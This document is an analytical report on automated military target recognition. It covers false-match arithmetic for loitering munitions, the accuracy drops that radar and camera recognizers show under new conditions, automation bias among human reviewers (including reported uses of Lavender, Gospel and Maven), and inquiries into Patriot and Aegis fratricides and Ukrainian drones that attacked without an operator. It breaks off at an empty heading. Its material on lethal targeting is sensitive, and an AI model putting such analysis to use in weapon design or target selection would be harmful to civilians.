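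If a planner caps the probability of a false attack at 0.10, the detection rate has to fall to 29 per cent. The chance of attacking a real target drops to 0.711, and the chance that the weapon attacks nothing rises from about 5 to 19 per cent. That seems a modest loss for cutting false attacks by more than a third, but it depends on the weapon passing several real targets, so that it can ignore most of them and still attack one.

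Limiting false attacks reduced the chance of attacking the real target much more when there was one target whose position was roughly known. Kish and colleagues had the weapon spiral outwards from the estimated position to a fixed radius, ten times the standard deviation of the position error. Without a cap on false attacks, it attacked the target with probability 0.615 and a false target with probability 0.385. Using a stricter threshold to cap the probability of a false attack at 0.20 cut the probability of attacking the real target to 0.057, which makes the weapon nearly useless. Results improved substantially when the sensor could in effect switch off partway out, because the outer part of the search area contained many false targets and almost no chance of the real one.

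Kish and colleagues also show why a search designed only to hit targets becomes more dangerous towards the end. Without a cap on false attacks, and with targets equally likely anywhere, the best plan is to accept weaker and weaker matches as the flight runs out, because the weapon will soon be lost whether or not it attacks. They call this a "go for broke" tactic. With a tight cap, the best plan is to keep the threshold for accepting a match close to constant.

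### Radar images in unfamiliar places

Few test results for military recognition software are public, and the most detailed come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected as an aircraft flies past. It works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested their software on MSTAR, a US set of 1990s radar pictures of ten military vehicles. Modern software scores about 99 per cent on it.

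That score is much less impressive than it looks, because a network can often identify the vehicles from the ground around them. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the vehicle in every MSTAR picture, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and trained a network on what remained. The network still named the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Other researchers had warned about this problem in 2004 and 2005, but the benchmark stayed in use.

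In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a larger dataset to replace it, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. They tested ten recognition methods, first with the same conditions in training and test, and then with one condition changed between the two. Random guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time.

| Difference between training and test | Best accuracy of any method |
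|---|---|
| None | 96.4% |
| A different radar band | 89.2% |
| Different polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| Steeper viewing angles (trained at 15°, tested at 30° to 60°) | 43.1% |
| Cluttered scenes after training on simple ones | 33.6% |
| Sides of the vehicle that were not in the training pictures | 29.0% |

Changing the sensor reduced performance somewhat, and changing the terrain or viewpoint reduced it far more. Even the table's figures overstate how well a weapon would do, because they show the best method for each row and a weapon would carry only one method. The method that performed best under matching conditions fell to 19.5 per cent in new scenes.

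Shaya then used the new set to find out why accuracy falls so much when the scene changes. A network trained on sandstone and bare soil scored 96.8 per cent on further pictures from those scenes, but 22.8 per cent in factory, urban and woodland scenes. When Shaya trained and tested the network with the background removed, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 per cent. The background therefore caused some of the errors, but more than two thirds of the answers were still wrong without it.

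Another of Shaya's experiments shows what can happen when Work's safeguard, the library of approved targets, has gaps. Shaya trained a network on pictures of 30 vehicle types from both a shallow and a steep angle, and of ten more types from the shallow angle only. At the steep angle, it misidentified 89.5 per cent of the pictures of those ten types as one of the other 30. It did quite well on the 30, with 68.6 per cent right, so a user might well have thought that it worked at that angle. The network had to choose one of the 40 names, whereas a weapon can reject a match below its confidence threshold, and a strict threshold might have caught some of these errors.

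Telling apart the forty civilian vehicle models in these tests is harder than telling a launcher from a lorry, because many of the models look alike. A commander also wouldn't care if software confused two kinds of saloon car. The absolute scores therefore don't apply to a weapon. The size of the drop in scores is harder to dismiss, because the vehicles and the task stayed the same and only the surroundings or the viewpoint changed.

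### Cameras, camouflage and weather

Camera-based software has similar trouble. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They measured its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that depends on finding a vehicle, naming it correctly and drawing a close box around it, and is not the percentage of vehicles the software gets right. On the seven types that also had camouflaged pictures, the score fell from 86.6 without camouflage to 56.8 with it. Foliage and netting lowered the score most. Adding artificially camouflaged pictures to the training set raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9.

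Most of these pictures were taken close up from the ground, and a person could see the vehicle clearly in them. The detector's main difficulty was telling one vehicle from another, and images taken from above by a weapon a kilometre away would show less of the detail needed to do that.

Camouflage can endanger civilians as well as protect the vehicle under it. It lowers d but leaves f unchanged, because civilian vans are not camouflaged. If camouflage cut the detection rate in the farmland example from 0.90 to 0.50, the software would make 3.0 correct matches and 3.0 wrong ones, so half of its selections would be wrong. The number of wrong matches would be the same as before, but it would rise if a commander sent more weapons or extended the window to make up for the missed launchers.

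In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 80 new military videos from France and Norway, with snow, some rain, and trees that partly hid the vehicles. The footage was private, so no developer could have trained on it. The best model reached an average precision of 29.3 per cent, even though it only had to find people and vehicles, not identify which vehicles were military. On a stricter version of the measure, no model scored above 10 per cent for small objects seen from the air.

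These scores don't measure how well weapons in service perform. Developers had trained the models on civilian pictures, and some low scores came from boxes drawn around a tank that left out its gun barrel, which hardly matters if the model has found the tank. Liezenga and colleagues conclude only that software for military use still needs training on military data from the conditions where it will operate. A force has less chance to collect such data for the terrain where it will be sent to fight than for the terrain where it trains.

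Other work supports this but doesn't give an error rate that a planner could use. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, simulated aerial images in six kinds of weather so that researchers could measure the effect of testing a system in weather that differs from its training data. Infrared sensors work in the dark, but according to *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), differences in place, time of day, weather and sensor still make it hard for drone software to handle unfamiliar data. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) reports that changes in the target's configuration also degrade radar recognition. A launcher may return quite different echoes with its tubes raised than with them lowered.

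### Decoys

None of these tests included decoys, the look-alikes most likely to fool the software. An ordinary lorry resembles a launcher by accident, but an enemy builds a decoy to match the target profile and can test it against captured sensors or similar software. The software may match a good decoy about as often as it detects a real launcher, and the enemy decides how many decoys to deploy.

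Suppose an enemy adds ten decoys to the farmland and the software matches 80 per cent of them (again, an invented figure). It would now make 5.4 correct matches and 11.0 wrong ones, so 67 per cent of its matches would be wrong. Hitting a decoy in an empty field wastes a weapon but harms nobody, whereas hitting one beside a farmhouse endangers the people inside. A stricter threshold would do little to prevent this if the decoy scores as high as a launcher.

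### Why a laboratory figure doesn't give the error rate in a box

Suppose a manufacturer tests its software on 100 launchers and 100 lorries, and the software gets 95 of each right. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy, and only 5 per cent of the vehicles labelled as launchers were lorries. On the farmland, with six launchers and 60 look-alikes, the same software would be wrong in 34 per cent of its selections. With 600 look-alikes, it would be wrong in 84 per cent. The software's d and f are the same in all three cases. The error rate changes with the mix of vehicles, and the commander has to deal with whatever mix is in the box rather than the one the manufacturer chose for its test.

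In practice d and f would change too, as the radar and camera tests show. Most published tests also don't measure how often software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military target, which is the rate that matters most to the people in the box. Liu and colleagues used only civilian vehicles, Stein and colleagues used only military ones, and Liezenga and colleagues put both into one class, so none of them measured that rate.

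Human performance is no easier to express as a rate. The US research organisation CNA (2018) attributed about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. That is a share of casualties, and it doesn't reveal how many of the people and vehicles that soldiers looked at they got wrong. CNA recommended that states compare autonomous and other weapons by their rates of mistaken attack, which would require figures of the same kind for both. (Whether a person who reviews the software's matches would catch the wrong ones is the subject of the next section.)

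Commanders have better ways to estimate the number of look-alikes. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan used surveillance to learn what normal civilian activity looked like in an area before an operation, and CNA reports that this and related changes reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions. Similar surveillance of a kill box could give a rough count of the lorries that use a road through it between 14:00 and 15:00. The count would apply only to that hour and that road, and a harvest or a crowd of refugees could make it useless by the next day.

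Testers have to measure the false-match rate, f, in trials. To be 95 per cent confident that f is below 1 per cent, they would have to show the software about 300 look-alikes with no false matches. These would have to be different vehicles, chosen to represent the traffic in the box and seen from the angles at which the weapon would approach, because 300 pictures of one lorry would show only how the software treats that lorry.

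## Do people catch the machine's mistakes when they approve its targets?

Suppose the loitering munition over the farmland has a working data link. It sends a picture of each match to an operator and strikes only what the operator approves. In the invented example's starting case, the software averages 5.4 correct matches and 3.0 wrong ones. The operator has to reject the wrong matches without rejecting too many actual launchers.

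The best-studied obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead an operator to accept a wrong recommendation, such as a timber lorry marked as a launcher (an error of commission), or to overlook something because the software didn't flag it (an error of omission). People also sometimes reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

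Approval makes the strikes more accurate only if the operator approves wrong matches less often than right ones. If c is the share of correct matches that the operator approves and w is the share of wrong ones, the formula for the wrong share becomes

wfL / (cdT + wfL)

If an operator approves every match, 36 per cent of the approved matches are wrong. Rejecting half the matches at random leaves that share unchanged, although the weapon then hits fewer vehicles.

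### Accepting a wrong recommendation

Some military personnel already do a similar job. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested 36 active-duty US personnel with formal training in searching sonar images of the seabed for threats. Software circled possible targets, and the operators accepted or rejected each circle. The software produced about as many false alarms as systems in service do. In the first sessions, before the operators lost any sleep, they accepted 27 per cent of the false circles and rejected 22 per cent of the correct ones.

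If the drone operator did equally well, an average of 4.2 launchers and 0.8 look-alikes would pass review, and the share of wrong targets would fall from 36 to 16 per cent. That is a large improvement, but about one strike in six would still hit the wrong vehicle. The result could easily be worse on farmland, because a lorry that the software misclassifies as a launcher may also look like one to a person viewing the same picture.

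People do worse when the correct answer depends on information the software doesn't have. The US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that commanders could redirect in flight, and expected to launch up to 128 in one strike. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain gave 64 undergraduates a printed table of missiles and targets and asked them which missile to divert to a newly discovered target. Each student did this once with a computer's ranking of the missiles and once without. For half the students, the briefing included intelligence that the ranking algorithm couldn't take into account, so the top-ranked missile was the wrong choice.

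The students decided faster with the ranking, and the effect was large (partial eta squared 0.374). The ranking made no significant difference to their overall accuracy (p = 0.222), but those who saw a wrong ranking made more mistakes than those who saw a right one (p = 0.024). The students were choosing a weapon rather than a target, but an officer who knows that refugees have just reached a road is in a similar position, because the software's score doesn't reflect that knowledge.

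In the largest experiment, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries 7 or 10 seconds to judge from features such as its wings and tail whether a plane belonged to their own military or an adversary's. An "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures measure how easily the advice swayed people, and include switches from a wrong answer to a right one.

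Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated probability of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. As a share of all trials analysed, including those with correct advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the public in 9.0 per cent.

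Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, according to Kahn and colleagues. That figure is probably too high. The analysis covers about as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice in total, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, when wrong advice contradicted participants' first answers, they also followed it more often than the 8 and 18 per cent suggest.

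*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher rates from a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with an enemy or ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online.

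These results probably differ partly because of what people could check. In the easier aircraft rounds, the picture showed enough to settle the question, which is closer to the situation of an operator with a sharp picture of a lorry. In the drone task, a participant who doubted the robot had only the memory of a brief glimpse, which is closer to the situation of an officer who sees a name and a score. Participants in both experiments also gave an answer before they heard the advice, whereas a reviewer usually sees the software's label first, which may make it harder to form an independent view.

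Researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) report an experiment that found the opposite of automation bias. People approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, especially if many civilians were at risk. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers warn against relying on a single study. People's reluctance to approve the system's recommendations also doesn't show that they can spot its errors, because a reviewer who distrusts the software may reject good recommendations along with bad ones.

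### Missing what the software did not flag

An operator who sees only the drone's matches can't do anything about the launchers the software missed, which averaged 0.6 in the starting case. Software that looks for launchers also doesn't mark people near them, such as a family picking fruit, and this omission is more dangerous for civilians. An operator concentrating on whether the vehicle is a launcher may not look at the edge of the picture.

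The experiments provide less evidence about this failure. Kahn and colleagues couldn't test it because participants could correct an answer only if they had received advice. The sonar operators had to search the whole seabed, whether or not the software had circled anything. They found 79.4 per cent of the main targets with the software's help and 78.7 per cent without it, so the circles made no noticeable difference to their search. However, those operators had the full set of images, unlike a reviewer who receives a queue of matches.

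An article in War on the Rocks (2026), a defence commentary site, distinguishes ordinary automation bias from the problem created when software narrows the queue of targets before a commander sees it. A biased commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one. With a narrowed queue, the commander never sees the other options and may not realise that anyone has made a choice. The article puts more blame on institutions that reward speed than on the software. Better training in reading match scores wouldn't solve this problem, because the screen shows no score for the reviewer to question.

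### From a simulated task to a real strike

In an experiment, researchers can change one thing at a time, such as whether the advice is right, and see how people's decisions change. This gives good evidence that wrong advice causes mistakes, but it can't show how often people make them in a command post. Some differences between the two settings would make mistakes more common in a command post, and others would make them less common.

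Experiments may exaggerate automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, because participants have little reason to care. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes a study in which 39 of 40 people acted on wrong automated advice that they could have checked. But the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of the bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that did find it used paid online workers, who judged matters they had no stake in or knowledge of.

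These experiments may also understate how often reviewers miss mistakes. Participants in the aircraft and drone tasks received wrong or contradictory advice very often, which should have kept them alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more automation-bias errors when the software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. So if a force buys better recognition software or sets a stricter threshold, it may get fewer wrong matches, but its reviewers may be less likely to notice them.

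Simulations leave out the enemy, the commander waiting for an answer and the deaths. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedure. Smith and colleagues reproduced one hardship of operations by keeping their participants awake for about 24 hours. The tired operators accepted no more false circles than before. But by the last session, their average confidence in their own false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5 on a five-point scale, so their confidence was a poorer guide to which detections a commander should trust.

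### Lavender and Gospel

In Gaza, Israel has used software to help compile the target set itself. The journalist Yuval Abraham described two such systems in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, drawing on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Abraham's April 2024 article reported that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. People who scored above a cut-off, in effect a confidence threshold, became candidates for attack. Officers told Abraham that lowering the cut-off added more people to the list.

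Abraham's sources said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the military knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, because staff had checked a sample of several hundred names.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the legal definitions.

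If Abraham's figures are right and the 10 per cent error rate applies to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly marked. That is less than 0.2 per cent of a population of about 2.3 million, a false-match rate that would be excellent in a laboratory test. One officer would need about 206 hours, or 26 working days, to spend 20 seconds on each person the cut-off put on the list. The review would catch few of the mistakes, because checking that a target is male can't distinguish a fighter from a male neighbour with a similar pattern of phone calls.

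Sources disagree about how long operators spent reviewing each target. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, an advocacy article that calls for binding rules, repeats the claim that operators in Gaza spent "mere seconds" on a target. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think operators probably had more than seconds to decide on a strike. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. The two accounts may partly describe different tasks, since an officer could spend 20 seconds on a name while other staff spent hours on the strike. But if commanders knowingly accepted a cut-off with many errors, a careful reviewer at a later stage was working against the policy, and automation bias explains little about the result.

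Less is public about Gospel. The Israeli military has said that Gospel gives an analyst a recommendation, and that the goal is for the recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely. A match is reassuring if the analyst started from separate evidence, but an analyst who started from the recommendation may simply have agreed with it. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet that a machine introduced by its targeting staff produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, up from 50 a year in Gaza before that. Nobody has published an error rate for Gospel.

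### Where people approve targets in Maven

The US Maven Smart System, which marks possible targets on a shared display, has also made targeting much faster. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly relied on it to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

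Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg in 2024 that a person checks the result of every step that involves AI. By Moore's account, people confirm what the software has detected and later decide whether and how to strike it. The public record doesn't show how long those checks take, how many recommendations people reject, or whether the officer who approves a strike sees the original images or only the mark on the map.

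According to Hehir, the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of the Iran war. The number that passed through Maven is not public. If an officer spent ten minutes on each target, reviewing 1,000 a day would take 167 hours, or about 21 officers working eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could spare the staff, but a cell of 20 people would have to do nothing else. Using the software to cut staff may therefore leave too few people to check what it produces.

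### Does a brief approval count as judgment?

Carey argues in his Lieber Institute article that an operator who approves machine-generated targets in seconds is not exercising judgment. Such approval, he writes, often amounts to "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". DiNapoli (2026) similarly complains in *The End of the Loop* that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no minimum standard for what the person contributes. The phrase covers both an officer who studies the evidence and one who clicks "approve" without looking.

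Carey's description fits the review that Abraham's sources described. It also fits the drone simulation, where random advice persuaded most people most of the time. It doesn't fit the cadets, who had 10 seconds or less to identify an aircraft and usually kept their answer when the advice was wrong. A few seconds can be enough to compare the shape of a wing with a chart, but not to establish whether a man belongs to an armed group or whether an ordinary truck is carrying ammunition.

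The difference between c and w is therefore a better test of a review than its length alone, because it measures how much approval depends on the match being right. For the sonar operators, c was 78 per cent and w was 27 per cent, so their approval was evidence that a match was right. If an officer's two rates are the same, the signature adds no information, however long the officer took. A force could measure both rates in exercises, separately for each class of target, by slipping known look-alikes into the queue.

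Cummings describes a flight simulator experiment in which people who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of both kinds and performed better overall. Requiring justification might also counter what Cummings calls a "moral buffer", the sense of distance from one's actions that a computer interface can create. Adding approvers might not help, because people tend to feel less responsible for a task they share with a group.

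The evidence on training is mixed. The cadets' results are encouraging. They were more willing to change their answer when told the adviser was well tested, which is a sensible reason to trust it. But they were volunteers, had done better than the public in practice rounds and took part three years after the public did, so training is only one possible explanation. Cummings notes that earlier studies of training had conflicting results. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots.

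More time probably helps when there is something to look up. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had 16 people plan missile strikes and unexpectedly reversed the priorities near the end of one session. Time pressure doubled the odds that participants would ask the computer for a plan, but their overall performance didn't fall. The computer's plans always met the basic requirements, so relying on them was reasonable. None of these experiments measured how many wrong targets an extra minute of review would catch, which a commander would need to know to set a minimum review time.

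The case for changing the display is clearer. After their experiment, Cummings and Guerlain removed the ranking from the Tomahawk design. The software would still do the tedious work of calculating which missiles could reach the target, but the operator would choose among them. They also cite a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who had a computer's advice did better than unaided pilots when the advice was right and worse when it was wrong. The study's recommendation was to show people the current situation instead of telling them what to do, unless the advice is perfectly reliable.

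Even without a machine's advice, people can make mistakes if the display makes important information hard to read. When the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, controllers believed the plane was descending towards them, although it was climbing. Cummings blames the display, which didn't show the rate of change in altitude, so controllers had to work it out from successive readings during combat. Kahn and colleagues call this a case of algorithm aversion, because the crew rejected correct information from the Aegis system. The two explanations are compatible, since people can easily reject information that is hard to read.

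Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive the software's advice, or giving it only when they ask. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, a very different task from approving a strike. With such a measure, the drone operator might look at the picture first, write down what the vehicle appears to be, and only then see the label and score.

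A second source of information helps only if its errors are independent of the first's. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated enemy fighters. Ramos authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. No software had recommended the target. Ramos thinks AI that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but wants people to keep the decision to fire. An officer who trusted such a system too much would sometimes hold fire without good reason, which is usually safer than firing at the wrong people. The more dangerous mistake would be to treat the lack of a flag as confirmation of the target.

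## What happened after real strikes in which machine targeting was involved or suspected?

Experiments can isolate a false match or a hasty approval, but in combat it takes an inquiry to separate these errors from broken radios, tired crews and rules written for a different enemy. In the three best-documented cases, air-defence crews shot down friendly aircraft. There is much less evidence about two drone attacks in Ukraine, and the Pentagon has not published its findings on a missile strike that destroyed a school in Iran.

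### A Tornado that fitted the profile of a missile

Late on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, two Royal Air Force Tornados were flying back to their base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a US Army Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members instantly. The Patriot crew thought they were firing at an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars like theirs.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry. The Patriot missile crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it with Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a system that sends a coded signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, but got no reply. Their rules of engagement let them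 fire in self-defence, and they had about one minute to decide.

The software therefore classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and people then decided to launch. But the outcome depended heavily on the classification criteria, which others had programmed in advance. They had based these on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have, so the criteria were very broad and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought they should have been much tighter. Coalition aircraft regularly flew home over Kuwait, while Iraqi anti-radiation missiles were rare if there were any, so even a low false-match rate would have produced mostly wrong matches.

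Several other safeguards failed that night. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could query the encrypted IFF mode but had not loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon fired by itself. The people who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not taken the Patriots' positions and firing arcs into account.

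The army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew's training had covered generic threats but had not focused on recognising false alarms. According to the board, a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. The crew could not have known this, and waiting could have killed them if the symbol had been right.

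US Central Command ran its own investigation and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence, and nobody was charged or disciplined. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder, the device that answers IFF queries. The British board agreed that a reply from the transponder would have prevented the launch, but listed the IFF fault as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot or its crew.

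The two explanations call for different remedies, since a more reliable transponder does not correct a profile that also fits friendly aircraft. The recommendations in the British summary cover IFF, airspace planning and following up with the Americans. They do not include tightening the criteria, which were part of a US Army system. The inquiry took 12 months, partly because American technical data was difficult to obtain in a format that British systems could use, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*.

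### An F/A-18 and a change of mode

Eleven days later, a Patriot unit killed another friendly pilot. Two US Navy F/A-18s were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad on 2 April when they flew into the area a Patriot battalion was defending near Karbala. An early-warning aircraft had tracked them and reported them as friendly. The Patriot system also tracked them but did not match its tracks to the friendly ones, so the jets remained "unknown".

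The software then misclassified the leading jet as a ballistic missile that would land inside the defended area. CNA, drawing on its own 2005 study of combat identification in Iraq, reports that the operator ordered the firing units to switch to "operate" mode without having examined the track or monitored the information that identified the jet as friendly. A few seconds later, the system engaged the jet automatically.

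The Tornado's crew died after people decided to fire at one particular track. In the F/A-18 case, the order to change mode activated the system, which could then fire without anyone's approval. The crew's ability to quickly take back control of a Patriot, which Work points out, was little help here because the operator had a few seconds to countermand an order just given and no apparent reason to do so.

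These cases suggest that human approval is neither sufficient nor useless. A Patriot crew's approval didn't save the Tornado, because the crew had little information besides the software's label and a silent transponder. The operator in the F/A-18 case had access to better information, so a rule requiring operators to check each track before launch might have prevented the pilot's death. CNA attributes the shootdown to problems in how people and automatic systems worked together, and to several errors of human judgment. Its account mentions no disciplinary outcome.

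### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

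The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of the strike group's air defence. The group had just carried out its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, the kind of target the cruiser was there to destroy. Its crew mistook the returning jets for more cruise missiles, and the captain decided to shoot at them.

Aegis, the ship's combat system, contributed mainly by failing to show that the jets were friendly. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators who found that identification friend or foe (IFF) signals on the ship were sometimes stale, missing from the display or not matched with tracks from other sensors. The Link 16 data network, which normally reports the positions of friendly aircraft, had also failed repeatedly and was down for about three hours that evening.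 A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem involved Aegis software and affected other ships too. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the system.

So the software made the mistake much easier, but no published account describes an automatic launch. Air Force Times and The War Zone don't establish whether a watchstander or the software first labelled the jets as cruise missiles. They do report that the crew didn't know its picture was wrong. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the shift changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators didn't know the IFF had malfunctioned. The jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land.

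Other evidence suggested that the targets were friendly. Air Force Times reports that the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on one of the supposed missiles, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not give the order to hold fire for almost five minutes. Investigators judged the captain's decision "neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information available, but accepted that the captain's team had been unable to provide an accurate picture and that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Gettysburg had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown.

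This inquiry reached further up the chain of command than the Patriot inquiries did. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the risk that had built up in the strike group through faulty equipment and a lack of practice. It is hard to establish whether anyone was held accountable for these failures, because the Navy blacked out the names and punishments in the published report. A senior officer told The War Zone and other outlets, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world."

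It is unclear even why Captain Justin Hodges left command of the cruiser Gettysburg in January 2025. Air Force Times writes that the Navy relieved Hodges. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a post on a naval history blog, maintains that the change of command came before the inquiry ended and was not "for cause". The Navy's announcement fits the blog's version slightly better. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) states that the Navy removed the carrier's captain over a separate collision, but doesn't say the same of Hodges. It attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, weak backup among the cruiser's crew and poor cohesion in the group, and doesn't mention the software.

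### Ten drones near Bakhmut

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) reported a Ukrainian test from two years earlier, as described by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company. Ten of the company's drones flew to the front near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, in what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", with no video feed and no link to an operator. People chose the area, and the drones attacked what they found there.

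AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." This can't be literally true, because a drone that attacked everything its camera saw would also attack trees. The software must have had a list of target classes, which nobody has published. If the list was just "person" and "vehicle", the drones couldn't tell a soldier from a farmer, and civilians were protected only because people had picked a stretch of front line where few of them were likely to be. With a narrower list, such as particular military vehicles, the software would have had to do more to distinguish military targets from civilians.

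Piloted drones surveyed the area afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* gives the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". That tally doesn't account for all ten drones, and it can't show what each one had matched to a target before it struck. A drone that recognises nothing and crashes into a field leaves much the same wreckage as one that attacks a false match.

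Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and that Ukraine officially doesn't field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in being believed, but his claim contradicts official policy, which gives a defence supplier some reason to stay quiet. Ukraine's former defence minister has also since acknowledged other tests in Crimea of systems that select their own targets. The test probably happened roughly as described, but the details come from one person's account.

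None of these accounts reports a wrongful death or an investigation. Without video or logs from the drones, an investigator would struggle to identify a wrongful death if one had occurred. For example, the software would have classified a surrendering soldier only as a "person", and nobody was watching who could have noticed the surrender.

### The Zaporizhzhia petrol station

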